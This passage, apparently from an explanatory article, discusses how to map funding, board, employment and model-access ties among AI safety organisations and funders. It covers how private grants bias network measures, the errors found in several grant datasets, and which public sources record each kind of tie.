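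The payments map can also show changes that didn't happen. Ashgro's total in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is $723,000, less than half the previous year's total. Part of the fall comes from projects that kept their funding but changed payee. The Eisenstat programme's $500,000 is now payable entirely to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Agent Foundations technical research moved to another sponsor. Alignment Ecosystem Development stayed with Ashgro but is now listed as "AISafety.com", with its old initials in the purpose column.

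### What missing ties do to a map

Private grants distort a map in the other direction, by making organisations look less connected than they are. Suppose two funders, P and Q, could each fund any of six recipients, A to F. P funds A, B, C and D, while Q funds C, D, E and F. Eight of the 12 possible ties exist, so the density (the share of possible ties that exist) is 8/12, or 0.67. If three of the grants are private, an outsider sees a density of 5/12, or 0.42.

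The density is the same whichever three are missing, but the rest of the map is not:

| | All ties visible | Q's grants to C, D and E hidden | P's grants to A and B, and Q's to F, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Recipients P appears to fund | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Recipients Q appears to fund | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Recipients with both funders | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Are P and Q connected? | Yes | No | Yes |

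In the middle column, Q looks like a minor funder with no connection to P. If the three hidden grants were drawn at random from the eight, P and Q would appear unconnected in 20 of the 56 possible cases, or 36 percent. If all three belonged to the same funder, the chance would rise to 50 percent.

Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the Robustness of Centrality Measures under Conditions of Imperfect Data*, randomly added and removed nodes and ties in computer-generated networks. Measures of centrality, which score how important each node's position is, became less accurate smoothly and predictably as the errors increased, so an analyst could put margins of error on the scores. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network Sampling Coverage II*, studied real networks without assuming that data go missing at random, and found that the bias was worse when the missing nodes were central.

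The gaps in public AI safety funding data don't look random, because public lists leave out nearly all the grants of two of the largest funders, Longview and Macroscopic. Margins of error that assume random gaps would therefore be too narrow. A better test is to redraw the map with the suspected private ties added, and again with the doubtful matches removed. If two groups are connected in every version, the connection is probably real. The map-maker should disclose any connection that depends on a single name match.

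### Datasets that someone has already joined

Several projects have done part of this work. One of them, the EA Grants Database, is a recent website that collects grants from large funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. A script updates it from the funders' own lists in seconds, so it should be easy to maintain. Early users noticed that its smallest "grants" were errors in reading the data and that Coefficient Giving's entries stopped in September. The site's creator fixed both problems. Private grants are missing here too, because the funders' lists leave them out.

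Vipul Naik's Donations List Website records individual donations with their donor, recipient, date and source. Its source links help with checking old grants, especially where a funder has since rewritten its page. AI Watch, which Issa Rice created, lists the positions people have held at AI safety organisations. It can supply employment ties that tax returns omit, such as those of junior researchers. Both depend on a few people and much manual work, so coverage can vary a lot between funders and years. Before relying on either, an analyst could check how current it is by looking up a recent event, such as Moskovitz's grants in SFF's 2026 round.

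Commercial sites that repackage tax returns are convenient but need more checking. GrantExec labels Founders Pledge Inc's 2023 grants as 2024. Subtracting one year from every label wouldn't fix this, because the assets it lists for 2019 are ProPublica's figure for 2017. GrantExec also gives the wrong location for many recipients, placing Carnegie Mellon in Berkeley, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in Pittsburgh and the London charity Founders Pledge Ltd in Santa Monica. The locations seem to have moved to the wrong rows, so a program could not rely on them to confirm a name.

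Intellispect has the right tax year but calls Founders Pledge Inc "an independent organization" that is not part of a larger group. The British accounts describe it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Founders Pledge Ltd. Intellispect's wording may come from an IRS code about group tax exemptions, which has little to do with who controls a charity.

These sites can still help trace money back one step. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* counts 26 funders whose returns list a grant to the US charity, including a Goldman Sachs donor-advised fund. The count excludes entrepreneurs who gave directly, because they don't file such returns.

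Finding the same grant in two datasets doesn't confirm it if both copied it from the same funder's list. The EA Grants Database and Manifund's Trace, for example, both copy Coefficient Giving's list.

### Ties outside the records

Some of the closest ties involve no grant, board seat, shareholding or joint paper. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A reader may learn more about METR's work from this arrangement than from any of its grants, but tax returns and company registers don't record such arrangements, and outsiders know about this one because Anthropic chose to announce it.

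A map can include such agreements as a separate kind of tie, with the date, the number of people involved and who controls publication. It shouldn't treat them as evidence that the company controls the evaluator, because access may make the evaluator better able to criticise the company. Unpaid advice, friendships and informal requests for comment are even harder to map, because there is often no public record of them.

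The table below shows where to look for each kind of tie. "Some" means the source includes the tie only when the organisation or author chooses to mention it.

| Source | Grants | Board seats | Employment | Shareholdings | Joint papers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | US organisations above $5,000 | Yes | Senior or best-paid staff | Mainly controlled companies | No | No |
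| Form 990-PF | Yes, including foreign ones | Yes | Senior or best-paid staff | The foundation's investments | No | No |
| Companies House | Rarely | Yes, with dates | Rarely | Controllers, and shareholders in some filings | No | No |
| Charity Commission | Some, in accounts | Current trustees | Rarely | Some, in accounts | No | No |
| Coefficient Giving's database | Most of its own | No | No | Some | No | No |
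| SFF's table | Recommendations | No | No | No | No | No |
| LTFF's and FLI's lists | Their own, some without names | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAlex | Some funders, usually without amounts | No | Authors' affiliations | No | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Stock market filings | Rarely | Yes | Top executives | Directors, top executives and owners above 5 percent | No | Rarely |
| Announcements and reports on models | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
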